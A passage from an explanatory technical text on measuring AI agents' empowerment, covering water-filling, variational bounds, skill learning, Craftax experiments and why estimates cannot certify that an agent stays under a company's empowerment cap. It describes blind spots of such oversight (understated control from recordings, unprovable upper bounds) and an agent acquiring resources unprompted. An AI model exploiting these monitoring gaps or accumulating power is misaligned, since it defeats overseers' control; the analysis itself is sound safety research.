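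A learned model can also cause the opposite error, making empowerment look too low. Where the model has little data, its predictions are uncertain, and the calculation treats that uncertainty as noise. Salge and colleagues ask how to tell truly random states from states the model has little data on. If an overseer uses the model, this error is dangerous, because an unexplored part of a computer network would look like a place where the agent has little control.

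### Gaussian noise and water-filling

A different simplification removes the list of sequences altogether. Suppose that small changes in the agent's actions cause proportional changes in what it later senses, plus some bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise:

S = TA + Z

Here A contains all the motor settings over the horizon, T is a matrix of gains that gives the effect of each setting on each sensor reading, and Z is the noise. The formula also needs a limit P on the average power of the actions, since an agent that could push as hard as it liked could drown out any noise. Empowerment is then

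E = max ½ log₂ [det(TKTᵀ + N) / det N], taken over all K with trace(K) ≤ P

K describes how much the actions vary and how they vary together, and N does the same for the noise. The trace of K is the total power. The determinants measure volume, so the formula in effect gives how many noise-sized regions fit inside the region of outcomes the agent can produce.

A standard matrix operation, singular value decomposition, splits the problem into independent directions of control. If the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, the formula becomes

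E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ²Pᵢ), taken over all ways of dividing P into powers Pᵢ

where σᵢ is the gain in direction i. Engineers find the best division by "water-filling". They picture a tank with an uneven floor, whose height in each direction is 1/σᵢ², and pour in an amount of water equal to P. The depth of water in each direction is the power it should get.

Suppose a robot has two directions of control, with squared gains of 4 and 1. The floor heights are 0.25 and 1. The first 0.75 units of power all go to the stronger direction and give 1 bit. After that, the water covers both parts of the floor, and the two directions share any further power equally. With 2.75 units in total, the powers are 1.75 and 1, and empowerment is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 bits.

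The calculation needs matrices whose size grows only in proportion to the number of steps, which makes long horizons feasible, but the formula describes only small nudges around the course the world would take anyway. Salge and colleagues point out that it blurs the sudden appearance of new options, such as a box coming within reach, which empowerment is otherwise good at detecting. Effects also aren't always proportional to actions, as when turning a key a tenth of the way doesn't open the door by a tenth. Typed commands don't allow small nudges at all, since changing one character can turn a harmless line into one that deletes a database. Salge and colleagues derive no bound on the error, so the result can't be treated as a lower or upper bound on the true empowerment.

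The power limit also affects which states rank highest. Suppose another position gives the robot a single direction of control, with a squared gain of 5. With 0.75 units of power, this position has higher empowerment than the one above, at 1.12 bits against 1. With 2.75 units its empowerment is lower, at 1.94 bits against 2. Salge and colleagues saw a similar reversal with a pendulum. An agent seeking empowerment usually swung the pendulum upright, but with enough power the agent could leave it hanging, because every state was reachable from there. They chose a limit on average power mainly because it makes the problem solvable, but thought a fixed range for each motor would often be more realistic.

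Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, also used Gaussian formulas, but they calculated the divergences directly instead of using Jung's sampling, so that the actions could be continuous too. They intended the method for real robots but tested it only on a simulated pendulum.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) extended water-filling to several agents in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. Each agent treats the effects of the others' actions as extra noise and divides up its power accordingly. This changes the noise for the others, so they adjust their own allocations, and the agents repeat this until none can gain by changing its allocation alone.

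In one experiment, two pendulums were joined by an elastic tendon, and each had a motor. The calculation looked 130 steps ahead, so even with just two settings per motor, one agent would have had about 10³⁹ possible sequences to list. When each agent sought its own empowerment, a much stronger agent tended to hold itself upright and restrain the other, while agents of similar strength could both get upright. In a simulated flock of 125, ordinary flocking rules made all the agents face the same way, and their average empowerment fell. When the agents sought empowerment instead, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

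These results rely on the same approximation of small nudges and on treating everyone else's choices as random. The calculation would therefore count the choices of the friend in the corridor as noise that reduces the locked-in woman's control, even though she depends on the friend to get out.

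## Learned estimates in large worlds

In a large world, there are too many action sequences to list, and the outcome probabilities are usually unknown. Researchers can instead let the agent act many times and train a neural network to guess from each outcome what the agent chose to do. If the network guesses well, the agent's choices must have affected the outcome. The quality of the guesses gives a lower bound, in bits, on the true mutual information between choices and outcomes.

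### A lower bound from guessing

Let Z be the agent's choice, which may be an action sequence or the code of a skill, and let S be the state it leads to. Because mutual information is symmetric, one can start from the uncertainty about the choice:

I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(Z) + avg[log₂ p(z|s)]

Here p(z|s) is the true probability that the agent chose z, given that it ended up in s, and avg[ ] is the average over many trials. The experimenter decides how often the agent uses each skill, and so knows H(Z). Nobody knows p(z|s), so the network supplies a guess, q(z|s), in its place. This lowers the average by

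avg[log₂ p(z|s)] − avg[log₂ q(z|s)] = avg[log₂ (p(z|s) / q(z|s))]

The right-hand side is a Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over outcomes, and such a divergence is never negative. Therefore

I(Z;S) ≥ H(Z) + avg[log₂ q(z|s)]

This is called a variational lower bound because one varies q to make the bound as high as possible. The bound is exact only when q matches p.

Suppose the woman with the bad wiring chooses "on" and "off" equally often, and a friend who can see only the lamp guesses which one she chose. The lamp matches her choice nine times in ten, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the friend assigns 90% probability to the choice that matches the lamp, the bound is also 0.53 bits. If he assigns 99%, the bound drops to 0.32 bits, because he is badly wrong one time in ten. If he assigns 60%, it is 0.20 bits. No way of guessing gives a bound above 0.53 bits on average.

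The same formula can train the agent, which receives log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z) as a reward after each trial. With 30 equally likely skills, a confident correct guess by the network gives the agent almost log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. The agent therefore learns skills whose outcomes are easy to tell apart, while the network learns to tell them apart. Researchers call this skill learning. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) explain in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* that most methods fix how often the agent uses each skill and train only the policies, because a direct search over distributions of policies is intractable.

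The estimate can be lower than the agent's potential empowerment. Imperfect guesses put it below the agent's effective empowerment, which is itself below the potential unless the agent has learned the best possible set of skills.

### The first learned estimators

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) applied the bound to open-loop sequences of five actions. Their network predicted each sequence from images of the states before and after it. When they added a key and a locked door to one world, estimated empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door.

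They also compared their estimates with exact values in worlds of up to 400 states. Both peaked in the same places, and in a two-room world the correlation was 1.00. They point out that an agent choosing its next action needs only the location of the peak. But correlation ignores scale, so estimates half as large as the true values would have correlated just as well, and someone checking an agent's empowerment against a limit needs to know its actual size.

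Gregor and colleagues replaced action sequences with skills that react to what happens. In one of their worlds, the true empowerment is known. The agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits and could move either digit up or down by one, after which a random picture of the new digit appeared. There are 3.6 billion possible pairs of pictures but only 100 pairs of digits, and the agent's estimated empowerment was equivalent to 99.5 states.

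Their first algorithm was less successful because the agent tended to avoid unfamiliar states. The guessing network had not yet learned to interpret those states, so the agent earned a low reward for reaching them. The algorithm they used for the digits explored better, but *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) identifies a bias in its reward that keeps the algorithm from reaching maximal empowerment.

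Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, criticized variational bounds as often biased, unstable in training and data-intensive. Their method, LatentGCE, trains networks to represent states and action sequences so that the state's representation is a matrix times the action sequence's, plus Gaussian noise. Water-filling then gives the capacity of this learned channel directly. They call the estimator unbiased, but they derive no bound on how far this capacity is from that of the real channel.

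### One policy to gain options and another to use them

Skill learning usually starts from the same state every time. It can estimate that state's empowerment, but it doesn't lead the agent to states with higher empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Catherine Ji et al., October 2026) adds a second policy to do this.

For the first 100 steps of each training episode, the agent follows a seeking policy to try to reach a state with high empowerment. It then draws a skill at random and follows it for several hundred steps. The skills always start where the seeking policy stops, so the agent practises them in the states whose empowerment it needs to estimate.

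In the survival game Craftax-Classic, a skill is a direction, given as a list of 16 numbers. A network φ turns each state into 16 numbers as well, and the classifier scores how well a skill z fits a change from state s₀ to a later state s₊:

f = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)) / 0.1

The score is high when the state has moved in the skill's direction. The team trained φ on a contrastive task in which the classifier saw two states from the same episode and had to pick the skill the agent had followed from a batch of 4,096. The later state was taken a random number of steps after the earlier one, with an average of 20 in this game.

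The skill policy's reward is the classifier's score, corrected to make it a lower bound on mutual information. The method estimates a state's empowerment by averaging the reward that eight randomly drawn skills are expected to earn from that state. This estimate is the seeking policy's only reward.

The team tested the method in three simulated worlds, measuring empowerment in two ways in one of them.

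| World | State that counts | Seeking policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in an arena with a ball | All 42 numbers describing robot and ball | Walks to the central area and stays | Spread out across the arena |
| The same arena | Position of the ball | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| Gripper with three cubes in a corner | Positions of the cubes | Moves behind the cubes and stays | Knock them in different directions |
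| Craftax-Classic | Inventory | Gathers materials, builds a crafting table, makes tools | Mine, build and make more tools |

The team compared the method with LatentGCE and with Mohamed and Rezende's method in the arena and the cube world, and both older methods did worse. The team had rebuilt both because neither had complete public code. In the arena with all 42 numbers, the robot barely moved under either older method. When only the ball counted, the robot sometimes reached it under LatentGCE but then kicked it into a corner, where it could do little more with it.

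### Tools, houses and survival

Craftax-Classic is a faster version of Crafter, a game that resembles a flat Minecraft. The agent receives 1,345 numbers at each step and has 17 actions for moving, collecting, building, fighting, eating and drinking. The game has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to making an iron sword. In *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023), a standard learning agent failed at four of these: collecting a diamond, defeating a zombie and making the two iron tools.

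After a billion steps, the empowerment-seeking agent consistently reached 7 to 8 of the 22 per episode, with no reward for any of them. The best earlier result for an agent with no task reward was about 5.5, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), whose method had beaten three established exploration rewards.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the new method also used 0.9 extra simulator steps per game step to train its classifier, and the count of a billion excludes them. The full runs lasted two billion steps. Still, older empowerment methods had never worked in a world of this size, and the new method reached more achievements than methods designed for exploration.

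It remains far from mastering the game, as do more direct methods. An agent in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), trained to reach named goals in the same game, could make a stone pickaxe 91% of the time after a billion steps but never made an iron one.

Theorists had long expected an agent that seeks empowerment to gather resources, change its surroundings and stay alive, and this agent did all three. In one episode, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace, sleep or defeat an enemy. The agent also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Survival follows from the objective because a dead agent has no options, but an agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive without learning the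 more complex crafting.

Most strikingly, agents early in training surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. The team calls these structures houses and found examples in all five training runs. However, these examples come from selected episodes. Placing a table or a sapling also uses up items in the inventory, and only the inventory counted towards empowerment in this game, for reasons the next section explains. Some of the walls may therefore be a by-product of spending wood and saplings.

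For a company worried about an agent gathering resources, these results matter more than the achievement count. The agent acquired wood, tools and shelter because they increased an estimate of how many things it could do next, even though nobody had listed them as valuable.

### High estimates with little control

In several of the team's experiments, the estimate rose without a matching gain in control. A robot in a simulator without noise can, in principle, encode unlimited information in tiny differences in position. It might hold one joint at 30.001 degrees for one skill and 30.002 for another. A sensitive enough classifier can tell these positions apart, so the agent earns a high reward while hardly moving.

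The team countered this by adding random noise to the states before passing them to the classifier, so that only differences larger than the noise counted. They also kept the scoring formula simple. When they replaced it with a more flexible network, the estimate for the robot in the arena rose, but the robot's behaviour got worse. In the version where only the ball counted, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard method.

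Classifiers also overfitted to the starting state. Empowerment is defined for a given start, but a network trained that way in the 42-number arena fitted small details of each start, and the seeking policy hardly moved. The team therefore trained the classifier for the continuous worlds on pairs of states from anywhere in an episode, so it no longer estimates quite the quantity in the definition. In Craftax, training for a given start was the right choice, because the looser version reached many achievements but its empowerment estimate collapsed.

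The correction to the reward caused a similar conflict. Without it, the Craftax agent reached more than 9 achievements, the best result of all, but the quantity it maximized was no longer a lower bound on anything. When the correction applied from the start, the agent learned far fewer achievements, because the correction discourages exploration. The team left it out for the first 30% of training, phased it in, and applied it fully for the last 20%.

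The proof that the method improves a lower bound assumes a perfectly fitted classifier, and the team acknowledges that this doesn't hold for neural networks. A variational bound is valid on average over fresh outcomes, but a network that has memorized its training examples can score higher on them than the true mutual information. A bound can fail badly in practice. In the team's tests, Mohamed and Rezende's method gave unstable and very large estimates at the start of training, before the agent had learned to do anything.

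### Estimating empowerment from recordings

All these methods need the agent to try things out. For a robot near people or an agent with access to a bank account, it would be safer to work from records of past behaviour. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues), also published in October 2026, presents the first method for estimating maximal empowerment from such records.

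Recordings show what an agent did and what happened next, but not which skill it was following, so they contain no skill labels that a network could learn to predict. Garg and colleagues instead train a model of where each of 50 imaginary skills would lead. The model relies on the rule that where a skill leads from one state must agree with where it leads from the next, and the recordings contain many pairs of neighbouring states. A policy then adjusts the skills to make their futures as distinct as possible, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. The empowerment estimate is the mutual information between skill and future, calculated from the model.

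They call the true empowerment of these worlds intractable, so they judged the estimates by whether the maps made sense. In a maze, the estimate was highest at two corridor junctions and low in dead ends. In a maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, it fell sharply at each teleporter entrance. In a recording of a robot playing with a ball, the estimate rose as the robot approached the ball, dropped when the robot kicked it away, and rose again as the robot walked back. When a robot arm lifted a cube, the estimate fell because the gripper had to stay closed to hold it.

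Garg and colleagues adapted four existing estimators to work from recordings, and none gave a map comparable to their own. One used 15 skills and gave its maximum possible value, log₂ 15 or 3.9 bits, almost everywhere. They described another as "virtually unbounded." A third captured the coarse pattern but was noisy. These estimators had the same recordings to work with, so the choice of method can determine whether the estimates sit at their maximum, grow almost without limit or form a plausible map.

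The estimate was then used to guide exploration in new tasks, by giving the agent a bonus for actions that lead through high-empowerment states. Across nine combinations of task and recording, the bonus improved on the basic agent in five and made no clear difference in the other four. The result reported for each combination is the best from several bonus sizes, which favours the method somewhat. The improvements show that the estimate ranks states usefully, but they are little evidence that the number of bits is right.

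One of their failures shows that checking an agent from recordings can understate its control. In one dataset, the robot nearly always dribbled when it was near the ball. When the penalty for straying from the recorded behavior was set ten times higher than usual, the imaginary skills all dribbled there too, and the map showed low control exactly at the ball, where the robot had the most. Similarly, if an AI agent had always used its administrator password for the same routine backup, an estimate that stayed close to the record would include little of the control the password gives it.

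### Why a low estimate doesn't show that an agent is under a cap

Suppose a company caps an agent's empowerment at 8 bits and a learned method estimates it at 6. Even if that estimate is a valid lower bound, the true value may be 20. A lower bound can show that the agent is over the cap, as 9 bits would, but it can't show that the agent is within the cap, however low the bound is.

Some methods could not produce a large value even with perfect training. Garg and colleagues use 50 skills, so their measure cannot exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. The corrected reward in *Scaling Empowered Agents* compares the true skill with 1,023 others, which limits it to log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. These limits matter little for an agent looking for the best state, but if a company used either measure to check that agents stayed under a cap, and the cap were above the measure's limit, the check would be useless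 because every agent would pass.

There is a deeper limit on what anyone can learn from samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns N samples into a number and that, whatever the true distribution, gives at most the true mutual information with 99% probability. They prove that with 50 samples or more, such a method will, with at least 96% probability, give no more than

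2 ln N + 5 nats

or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits. A million samples can certify at most 47 bits and a billion at most 67. Every two further bits take twice as many samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) draws the same general conclusion, that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information to be certified, and *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the limit to a wider family of measures.

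The reason is the same as in the birthday puzzle. If someone draws a million samples from a million million equally likely outcomes, there is a better than even chance that no outcome comes up twice. The samples then look just as they would if there were vastly more outcomes. A method that has to be right in both cases can't give an estimate higher than the smaller number of outcomes allows, which is about 40 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a million million.

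An agent that writes text can have more than 67 bits of empowerment. If it can save any line of 20 keyboard characters to a file, choosing each from a set of 95, that ability alone gives it 131 bits. A method that assumes nothing about how the agent chose the lines could not certify this figure from a billion recordings of it saving files.

An experimenter who can give the agent instructions can do better. She can pick 1,000 lines at random, ask for each one, and compare the files. If all 1,000 are correct, she can be 99% sure that the failure rate is below half a percent, which certifies more than 130 bits. McAllester and Stratos's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers methods that must work for every distribution. She knows the distribution of the lines because she chose it. So their limit applies most directly to recordings, and much less to skill learning with a known set of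 skills.

McAllester and Stratos also tested common estimators on artificial data with a known answer. When the true value was 153 bits, a contrastive estimator given 128 samples at a time gave 7 bits. The classifier in *Scaling Empowered Agents* belongs to the same family. An estimator that subtracts one learned entropy from another gave 150 bits. It was by far the most accurate, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound, since both entropies may be too high and nobody knows which error is larger.

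Proving an upper bound would require showing that nobody could guess the agent's choice from the outcome better than a stated amount. A trained network can't show this, because a better network might find a pattern it missed. The proof would also need a lower bound on entropy. McAllester and Stratos compare lower bounds on entropy to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence" and conclude that it should not be surprising if such bounds are infeasible.

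Even a perfect upper bound on the information carried by one set of skills is not an upper bound on empowerment, which is the maximum over all possible sets. The Blahut-Arimoto upper bound does apply to that maximum. A network could supply the mixture of outcomes it requires, because any mixture gives a valid bound. But the calculation has to score every action sequence. Over 20 steps, the average reach of the estimate in Craftax, there are 17²⁰ (about 4 × 10²⁴) action sequences, and many more policies that react to what happens.

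One could train another agent to search for the behaviour with the highest score. It would find one with a high score, but it might never try the highest-scoring one, such as typing a particular password. Scoring a behaviour also requires knowing the distribution of its outcomes, which again raises the problem of estimating entropy from samples.

Counting the possible outcomes gives an upper bound on empowerment. The inventory in Craftax has 12 entries. If these are six materials, each with a count from 0 to 9, and six tools that the agent either has or lacks, there are 64 million possible inventories, so empowerment over the inventory can't exceed about 25.9 bits. This bound is certain and needs no training. But it is the same for an expert player and for an agent that has just started and can't yet make a crafting table, so it can't show that either agent's empowerment is under a cap of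 8 bits.

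## How the choice of sensors, actions and horizon changes the number

The bound of 25.9 bits for Craftax comes from counting possible inventories. Including the agent's position on the map would raise the bound, even though the agent's abilities would be the same. Anyone who calculates empowerment has to decide what to include in the final state, which actions the agent has and how many steps to look ahead. These decisions change the number and can change which states rank highest.

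### What a coarser description loses

Let S be a detailed description of the final state and T a coarser one that anyone could work out from S. For example, S might give the exact brightness of a lamp and T only whether it is on. One can add up the information that the agent's actions A provide about S and T together in two orders:

I(A;S) + I(A;T|S) = I(A;T) + I(A;S|T)

On each side, the second term is the information that one description adds for someone who already has the other. T adds nothing to S, so the second term on the left is zero. The second term on the right can't be negative, and therefore

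I(A;T) ≤ I(A;S)

Making the description of an agent's sensor readings coarser can lower its measured empowerment but never raise it. By the data-processing inequality, the coarser description can't carry more information about the agent's actions than the original. This holds for every way of choosing the actions, so it also holds for the maximum over them, which is the empowerment.

If an agent's actions affect only things its sensors don't detect, its measured empowerment is zero, however large the effects are. In one of the first experiments, Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of a grid and mapped five-step empowerment. When the agent could push the box but sensed only its own position, the map was flat, as if there were no box. When it had the same actions but also sensed the box's position, empowerment was higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell could leave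 the box in different places. A box too heavy to push lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's way, whether or not the agent sensed it.

A resource can affect measured empowerment even if the description leaves it out, as long as the description includes something the resource can change before the horizon. A key in the woman's pocket isn't part of "where she is", but it changes where she can be a minute later. Stealing a password raises an AI agent's measured empowerment if the description includes the files that the password opens, but may make no difference if the description includes only the agent's bank balance.

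### Opposite rankings of the same two states

Suppose the woman in the locked room has either the key and an ordinary lamp switch, or no key and a lamp dimmer with eight settings, including off. In both cases she has a minute, everything works, and a camera records the lamp even if she has gone out to the corridor. The table gives her empowerment in each case under four descriptions.

| What the description includes | Key and switch | Dimmer, no key |
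|---|---|---|
| Where she is | 1 bit | 0 |
| Exact brightness of the lamp | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Where she is, and whether the lamp is on | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Where she is, and exact brightness | 2 bits | 3 bits |

The last two descriptions both cover her location and the lamp, and differ only in how finely they record the lamp. Yet they rank the two situations in opposite orders. A jailer would worry more about the key, but the most detailed description ranks the dimmer higher. Adding detail makes it less likely that something important is missing, but it doesn't make the ranking more sensible.

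Some comparisons between states hold under every description. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) treats one state as at least as powerful as another if it allows every future that the other allows. Any measure that never falls when futures are added, including empowerment, agrees with this ordering. Merging some outcomes can't reverse the ordering, because the merged futures of the first state still include those of the second. A woman with a key and a dimmer therefore never ranks below a woman with only the dimmer. Descriptions can disagree only when each state offers something the other lacks, as in Oberman's example of a wealthy person who is housebound and a poor person who can travel.

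The robot in *Scaling Empowered Agents* walked to the middle of the arena when its empowerment was measured using all 42 numbers, and to the ball when only the ball's position was used. The 42 numbers include the ball's position, so adding the rest can't have lowered the true empowerment of standing beside the ball. It raised empowerment more in the centre, where the robot has room to move its body in every direction. In both versions, the robot could use all 42 numbers to decide how to move. *Scaling Empowered Agents* restricted only what the classifier received when it scored the skills, so the information an agent acts on can differ from the description used to measure its empowerment.

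In Craftax, the same team measured empowerment over the inventory alone, leaving out health, hunger and thirst. Including them would have meant measuring control over their exact values, so a skill that lowered the agent's own health would have counted as control. If each had ten levels, an agent that could set all three at will would gain 3 × log₂ 10, or about 10 bits, as much as it would gain from being able to choose among a thousand inventories.

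### Splitting and merging actions

Changing the list of actions often makes no difference to an agent's empowerment. Adding a button that duplicates an existing one does not increase it, and neither does adding a button that does what one of two existing buttons would do, chosen by a coin toss.

A geometric result from Ji and colleagues explains why. They treat the distribution of states that each policy leads to as a point. They prove that empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball that covers all these points, where the distance from the centre is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A duplicate button adds no new point, and a coin-tossing button adds a point between two others, so neither changes the ball's size.

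Relabelling the actions doesn't change empowerment either. Suppose button A makes a character jump and button B makes it crouch in one version of a game, and the buttons are swapped in another. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that skills chosen to maximize empowerment carry over between states that differ in this way. The agent still has a "jump" skill and a "crouch" skill, but presses the other button for each.

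Duplicates can matter to an estimate, though, because many skill-learning methods choose equally often among a fixed number of skills. For the earlier switch with one reliable and one unreliable position, two equally common skills give less than the capacity. Five equally common skills reach it if three use the reliable position and two use the unreliable one. Ji and colleagues prove that choosing evenly from a continuous range of skills never loses capacity.

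Merging actions that have different results lowers the calculated empowerment. If an agent can run any of 1,024 commands, each with its own result, its empowerment is 10 bits. A company that logged all of them as one action, "run a command", would calculate zero, because it would be treating the agent's choice of command as noise.

The horizon counts steps, so dividing an action into shorter ones reduces the time a given horizon covers. If a robot chooses a new motor setting every hundredth of a second, ten steps cover only a tenth of a second, and the robot will seem to have little control over where it goes. Jung and colleagues point out that with steps this short, covering a useful stretch of time takes so many actions that the calculation requires too much computation.

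### Noise and resolution

There are only eight ways to set the dimmer, but a robot arm can be in infinitely many positions. Suppose the arm's final position equals the motor setting plus some Gaussian noise with variance N, and the average power of the settings is 1. The Gaussian formula then gives

E = ½ log₂(1 + 1/N)

Empowerment is 3.33 bits with a noise variance of 0.01, 6.64 bits with 0.0001, and 9.97 bits with 0.000001. Each time the variance falls by a factor of 100, the typical error shrinks to a tenth and empowerment rises by about 3.32 bits. Without noise, empowerment has no limit because, as Salge and colleagues explain, a real number can store any amount of information in its digits.

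Unlike a physical system, a simulator has no natural noise level, so whoever calculates the empowerment has to assume one. The assumption affects more than the scale of the result. Jung and colleagues found that if the noise is small compared with the distance between outcomes, every action sequence appears to lead to a different outcome. Empowerment is then close to its maximum everywhere, so a map of it barely distinguishes one state from another.

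The assumed noise can also reverse a ranking. In the water-filling example, with 0.75 units of power, the robot position with a single strong direction of control ranked above the position with two directions. With 2.75 units, it ranked below. The formula depends only on the ratio of power to noise, so keeping the power at 0.75 and reducing the noise variance from 1 to 0.27 would also reverse the ranking. As the noise shrinks further, every independent direction gains bits at the same rate, so having more directions eventually matters more than having a strong one.

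Rounding positions to a fixed grid also keeps the number finite, but it creates errors. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. At 1.5, a step left takes it to 1.3, which rounds to 1, and a step right takes it to 1.7, which rounds to 2, so it seems to have 1 bit of control. At 1.0, both steps round to 1 and it seems to have none, although the line is the same everywhere. When there are few samples, a very fine grid makes the agent seem to have too much control, because each action appears to have a distinct result just by chance.

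A finer grid adds bits only if the agent can influence which of the smaller cells it ends up in. In an example from Ji and colleagues, each of two states is split in half, and every skill is equally likely to end in either half. Which half the agent ends up in gives no information about the skill it chose, so empowerment stays the same.

An agent may be able to influence differences that matter to nobody. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can be arbitrarily large even within a tiny region. Suppose a robot has a million skills, each taking it to a different spot within a millimetre of some point, and it arrives in time nine times in ten. Its empowerment is 0.9 × log₂ 1,000,000, or about 17.9 bits. If its reward depends on where it ends up and changes by at most one point per metre, the average rewards of its best and worst skills differ by less than 0.002 points. Adding more spots within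 the same region can raise empowerment without limit, but the average rewards still differ by less than 0.002 points.

This is also why *Scaling Empowered Agents* doesn't treat a high estimate of empowerment as enough evidence, and separately measures how close the robot came to the ball and how many achievements the Craftax agent reached. For a robot, an overseer could set the noise to the smallest difference that matters, but this depends on the job. A millimetre matters far more in surgery than in moving furniture. For an agent that works on a computer, there is normally no noise to set. If it has time to fill a one-terabyte disk, it has eight trillion bits of empowerment over the disk's contents.

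### How far ahead to look

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment at several horizons for a maze of 100 cells. At one step, empowerment depends only on whether a wall is right beside the agent, so an agent in a small room whose walls are just out of reach scores the same as one in an open field. At five steps, the values range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to 46 reachable cells, and are highest in the well-connected parts of the maze. At a hundred steps, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere.

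A short horizon leaves out slow effects. A bank transfer that takes three days to clear adds nothing to an agent's control over the recipient's balance one day ahead. A long horizon can hide the difference a resource makes. If the woman in the locked room could persuade someone to let her out within a year, the key adds nothing to the places she can be a year from now.

The horizon can also change where empowerment is highest. Ji and colleagues divided a small room in two with a wall that had an opening in one corner. Their definition of empowerment uses a horizon of random length. With an average horizon of about two steps, empowerment was highest in the middle of each half. It was highest at the opening when the average was about twenty steps, since the agent could quickly get to either side from there.

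In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and his co-authors object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary, and show that in some worlds empowerment doesn't settle down as the horizon grows. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

Suppose a delivery driver leaves the depot each morning for one of two towns and has to be back each evening. From the morning, he can be in either town half a day ahead, so his empowerment over his location is 1 bit. Two half-days ahead he can only be at the depot, so it is zero. At three half-days it is 1 bit again, and it keeps alternating. With 64 towns to choose from, it would alternate between 6 bits and zero. Someone who looked exactly one day ahead, or one year, would conclude that he had no control over where he went.

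Turner and colleagues' second objection is that empowerment can miss choices made along the way. Suppose one diner chooses between two restaurants at noon and has to stay with the same one for dinner, while another can choose again in the evening. Each diner has two possible places to be at noon and two in the evening, so empowerment is 1 bit for both at either time, although the second diner has more control over the whole day. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the effect of actions on the whole path could fix this, and here it would give 1 bit for the first diner and 2 for the second. They still prefer POWER, Turner's own measure, partly because it settles to a definite value as the agent looks further ahead.

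*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) proposes adding up empowerment at many horizons, with less weight on longer ones. If each half-day counts for 10% less than the one before and the weights sum to 1, the driver with two towns has a steady empowerment of 0.53 bits. This removes the jumps, but someone still has to choose how quickly the weights fall, which has much the same effect as choosing a horizon. Ji and colleagues' random clock also averages over many moments, and their highest point still moved.

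Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv developed another alternative, "soft-horizon" empowerment, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, using the games Sokoban and Pac-Man. It groups action sequences into strategies by how much their possible futures overlap, and adds a prediction of how useful a state will be later.

### Whether the choices bring goals back in

Catenacci Volpi and Polani write in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* that the original definition of empowerment doesn't depend on any outside goal. Salge and colleagues call it task-independent "apart from minor niche-dependent parameters".

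The choices of sensors, actions and horizon seem to matter. The Craftax team left out hunger because they didn't want their agent to practise starving itself, which is a judgement about what is worth controlling. In each experiment, Jung and colleagues informally chose the shortest horizon that produced the effect they wanted. Salge and colleagues suggest choosing sensors to direct behaviour. For example, an agent that should concentrate on moving around could calculate its empowerment from a location sensor alone.

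Two results from Ji and colleagues show that including everything and treating it all equally doesn't avoid the problem. They first consider a world with a finite number of states, where each state's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution. The agent learns the rewards and then picks its best skill. They prove that its expected return is at least a fixed multiple of the information its skills carry, so in this setting empowerment guarantees some ability to pursue whatever goal comes up. But the guarantee depends on every state being equally likely to matter. If some differences between states matter more than others, the guarantee weakens and can disappear completely. They also construct worlds where an agent has arbitrarily high empowerment that doesn't help it, because the rewards depend only on things its skills don't change.

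The choice of description determines what the agent's control is over, but it still doesn't give the agent a goal. Counting only the ball's position doesn't specify where the ball should go, and the robot learned to kick it in many directions.

One reply is that the agent's body already determines the choice, because Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment for whatever sensors and actuators an agent has. On this view, the rounding that misled the agent on the line would be correct if its sensors really were that coarse.

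A designer chooses an artificial agent's sensors, but could try choosing them to maximize empowerment. Klyubin and his co-authors did this in a simulation. An agent lived on a grid with a substance that was most concentrated at the centre. Each sensor sampled a cell at a fixed position relative to the agent, and the agent learned only which sensor had the highest reading. Simulated evolution arranged the sensors to maximize empowerment, with a small penalty for each sensor. As Salge and colleagues report, the best arrangement depended on where the agent started, so maximizing empowerment did not yield a single best set of sensors. At moderate distances from the centre, the best arrangement showed the agent roughly where the centre was in two dimensions. Far away, it showed only the direction.

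Salge and colleagues point out that if an agent senses its own past actions, every action sequence leads to a different final sensation, so empowerment is at its maximum in every state. Agents built on language models usually do sense their past actions, because the text they write becomes part of their next input. If such an agent can write 1,000 characters, choosing each from a set of 95, its own text alone gives it about 6,570 bits of empowerment, whether or not anyone receives it.

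### Learning what to include

A second reply is to let the agent learn a description from what it can control. Bastankhah and colleagues studied networks that take the states where an agent started and finished and predict which skill it used. If two places in a maze differ only in wall colour and the agent can do the same things in both, a network that keeps only what it needs for this prediction represents them in the same way as starting points. It distinguishes a locked door from an open one, because the agent can reach more future states when the door is open.

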